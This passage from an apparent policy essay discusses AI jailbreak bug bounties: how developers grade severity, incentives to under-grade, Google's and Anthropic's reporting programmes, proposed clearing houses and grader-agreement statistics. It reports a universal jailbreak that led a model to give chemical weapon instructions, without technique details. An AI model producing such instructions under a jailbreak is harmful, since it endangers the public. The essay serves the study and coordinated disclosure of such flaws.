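OpenAI's biology bounty works similarly. It covers one model in one product, runs for about three months, and offers $25,000 for a jailbreak that gets past all five of its test questions, according to the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The post also criticizes OpenAI for not disclosing which reports its more general safety bounty has accepted or rejected, or why.

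Developers have reasons to give jailbreaks low severity grades. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Gleave and Barton-Cooper add that a written record of a known danger could help somebody sue the developer for negligence, which is a reason not to answer a report at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. An understaffed safety team would explain the lack of a personal reply just as well as fear of a lawsuit would.

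Grading too low can also backfire, as Anthropic found when officials thought it was dismissing Amazon's finding. Outsiders have interests too. A researcher gains money and attention from a high grade, and FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for developers and governments and might get more work if independent grading became normal. Nobody has shown how often developers grade too low, because the rubrics and most of the decisions are private, but the incentives are reason enough to want a second opinion.

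### Why developers restrict reports

Gleave and Barton-Cooper agree that posting a powerful jailbreak openly would let other people use it before the developer had fixed it, but they object to how far the confidentiality agreements go. Anthropic's biology programme forbids participants to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without its consent, and a researcher who signs may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. There is a case for keeping the details of a fixed jailbreak private for longer, because they might help someone find a variant, but that doesn't seem to justify keeping them from the other company.

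Google has excluded jailbreaks from its reward programme since October 2023, when it extended the programme to generative AI. The scope published in Google (2023) also excluded harmful answers that were already online and anything harmful that people could already do with other tools, but it accepted hidden instructions that change a victim's account. Google was therefore judging flaws partly by availability and partly by deployment years before anyone drafted a severity scale. But it excluded every jailbreak that only produces forbidden content in the user's own session, even if the answers were not online.

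Brown and Jaycox (2024) give Google's reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its effect on other people is hard to assess. Google pays whoever reports a flaw first, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and there may be infinitely many. Staff also struggle to reproduce reports, because the same prompt may work only about once in a hundred tries. Someone who tries such a prompt 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work, and then can't tell whether the report was mistaken.

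Brown and Jaycox said Google would fund some researchers to study how to classify the impact of jailbreaks. Google still excluded jailbreaks from the dedicated AI bug bounty programme it launched in October 2025, saying that a reward programme wasn't the right format, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It asked people to use the feedback buttons in its products instead. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried the buttons and found no way to describe a technique and no sign that anyone would act on a report.

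They also quote Google as saying that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic trained its new Fable 5 classifier in under three weeks, which supports their reply for one technique. Most of Google's objections are better arguments against paying for jailbreaks than against accepting reports of them. Duplicates, for example, matter much less when there is no prize for being first.

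On June 30, Anthropic announced an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Gleave and Barton-Cooper think pressure from the government explains why this programme is so much more open than the biology one. The timing fits, since Anthropic announced the programme on the day the export controls ended.

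An open programme may attract a large number of minor reports, and Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5. Software security already has this problem. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), which gives software flaws their standard identifiers, participants said AI-assisted discovery is adding to the work of sorting, checking and fixing reports. They stressed that more reported flaws don't necessarily mean more risk. A quick, rough grade becomes more useful as the number of reports grows, and an independent expert couldn't examine them all.

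### Appeals and a clearing house

Gleave and Barton-Cooper would let developers keep assigning the first grade for now. Each developer would publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and ideally researchers could appeal a grade to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and the developer would include it in published statistics. The arrangement is cheap, and it would expose a developer that regularly graded jailbreaks too low.

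How well an expert can judge an appeal depends on the evidence they see. Maple and colleagues face a similar problem with the MLCommons benchmark and propose giving authorised reviewers controlled access to the evidence without publishing working attacks. This could also work for appeals, although a developer might resist showing its monitoring records to an outsider.

In the longer term, Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, arranged fixes among the affected companies and coordinated publication afterwards. A clearing house for jailbreaks would check who was submitting, grade each report against a common rubric with the help of specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers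 would keep quiet for a limited period while developers worked on a fix. The clearing house would then help them publish and pay them a bounty funded by the developers.

Such a body could test several companies' models and assess the combined harm of interchangeable jailbreaks, which developers grading alone are likely to miss. But the developers would fund its bounties and help write its rubric, so it wouldn't be fully independent. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal.

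An earlier paper, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), argued that AI needed a structured process for disclosing flaws, like the one for software but covering more than security bugs. Organisers tried the idea that year at the hacking conference DEF CON, where an independent panel settled disputes over the reports. Longpre and colleagues take this as evidence that structured outside evaluation is feasible at scale. The panel's job was probably easier than grading a jailbreak's severity, because participants had documents setting out what the model was supposed to do, and comparing an output with a document is easier than estimating what a criminal would have done without the output.

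*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by 34 authors, makes a fuller case. Longpre and Appel summarise its main requests in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a centre that sends each report to everyone affected. The form would include how often the bad output appears, which would help with Google's trouble reproducing reports. Reporting a flaw does not currently guarantee a fix. Longpre said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that people either email the developer and hear no more about it, or post the flaw on social media to shame the company.

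FLARE-AI, which several of the same researchers released in July 2026, is a working version of the form. A reporter fills in at least six required fields, and up to 30 in total, and can send the report to several developers, databases and security bodies at once. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts review reports with Carnegie Mellon's AI incident team and arrange disclosure if they think it is warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Their review provides a rough judgment of a report's importance from people who don't sell AI models.

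Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI was a demonstration at launch and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It doesn't store reports centrally, which keeps it from becoming a target for thieves. A clearing house that graded jailbreaks would find this risk harder to avoid, because it would need to keep each jailbreak at least until it had finished testing it.

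### The government's part

On June 18, six days after the shutdown, the White House and Anthropic began drafting a joint framework for assessing risk, according to the Miami Herald, which cites Politico. Anthropic says government feedback helped with the severity scale it published in July, and it wants developers and governments to use the scale to discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. Shared terms alone wouldn't have settled the June dispute, because both sides could have accepted all four axes and still disagreed about whether Amazon's technique would reach Fable 5's more dangerous abilities.

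Anthropic also promised on June 30 to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and to share each new safeguard for government testing. It will take part in a clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities that President Trump ordered on June 2. Carnegie Mellon University expects CERT/CC and FLARE-AI to be able to send reports to such a federal clearing house.

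These commitments would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, much of the access that outside graders lack. Government testers may also know classified facts about who is trying to attack what. But Anthropic would still decide which jailbreaks are significant enough to report, so its grade would come first. The commitments include no rule for whose grade would prevail if the company and the government disagreed again.

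CAISI isn't neutral either, since it is part of the department that imposed the export controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers judged Fable 5's safeguards favourably, but that verdict would be more useful to outsiders if the test results were published with it.

### Would independent graders agree?

There appears to be no published test in which independent graders score the same jailbreak for severity, on Anthropic's scale or any other, so it is unknown how much a grade depends on who gives it.

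The nearest evidence concerns single answers. People agree well about those. Mu reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823 for the human labels in one collection of jailbreak responses, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Automatic graders can do much worse. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compares two of them on whether a response breached a safeguard, using three samples of 120 responses. They gave the same verdict on 78% to 87% of the responses, which sounds respectable. But two graders who both call most responses safe will often agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

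kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that in one sample the graders agreed 79% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.36. The other two samples gave kappas of 0.33 and 0.59. On a different model that refused nearly everything, agreement rose to between 90% and 93%, but kappa was still only 0.43 to 0.52. High agreement on severity grades could mislead in the same way if most reported jailbreaks are minor, because two graders might agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about the few serious ones.

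Graders will probably find it harder to agree on how severe a jailbreak is than on whether a breach occurred, because judging severity also requires them to choose a baseline and imagine an attacker. Even if they agreed, they could be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues describe even their own recommendations for jailbreak tests as a protocol for reporting and validation, not a validated measure of real-world harm.

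In a useful and fairly cheap trial, a developer's staff, government testers and outside specialists could each grade 40 fixed jailbreaks from the same evidence, without seeing the other groups' grades. The most important result would be how often they agreed that the capability gain was zero, since that judgment ends the scoring on Anthropic's scale. If the developer's staff consistently graded lower than everyone else, that would be direct evidence of the bias that Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect. If the outside specialists disagreed among themselves as much as the groups disagreed with each other, replacing the grader would achieve little without a clearer rubric.
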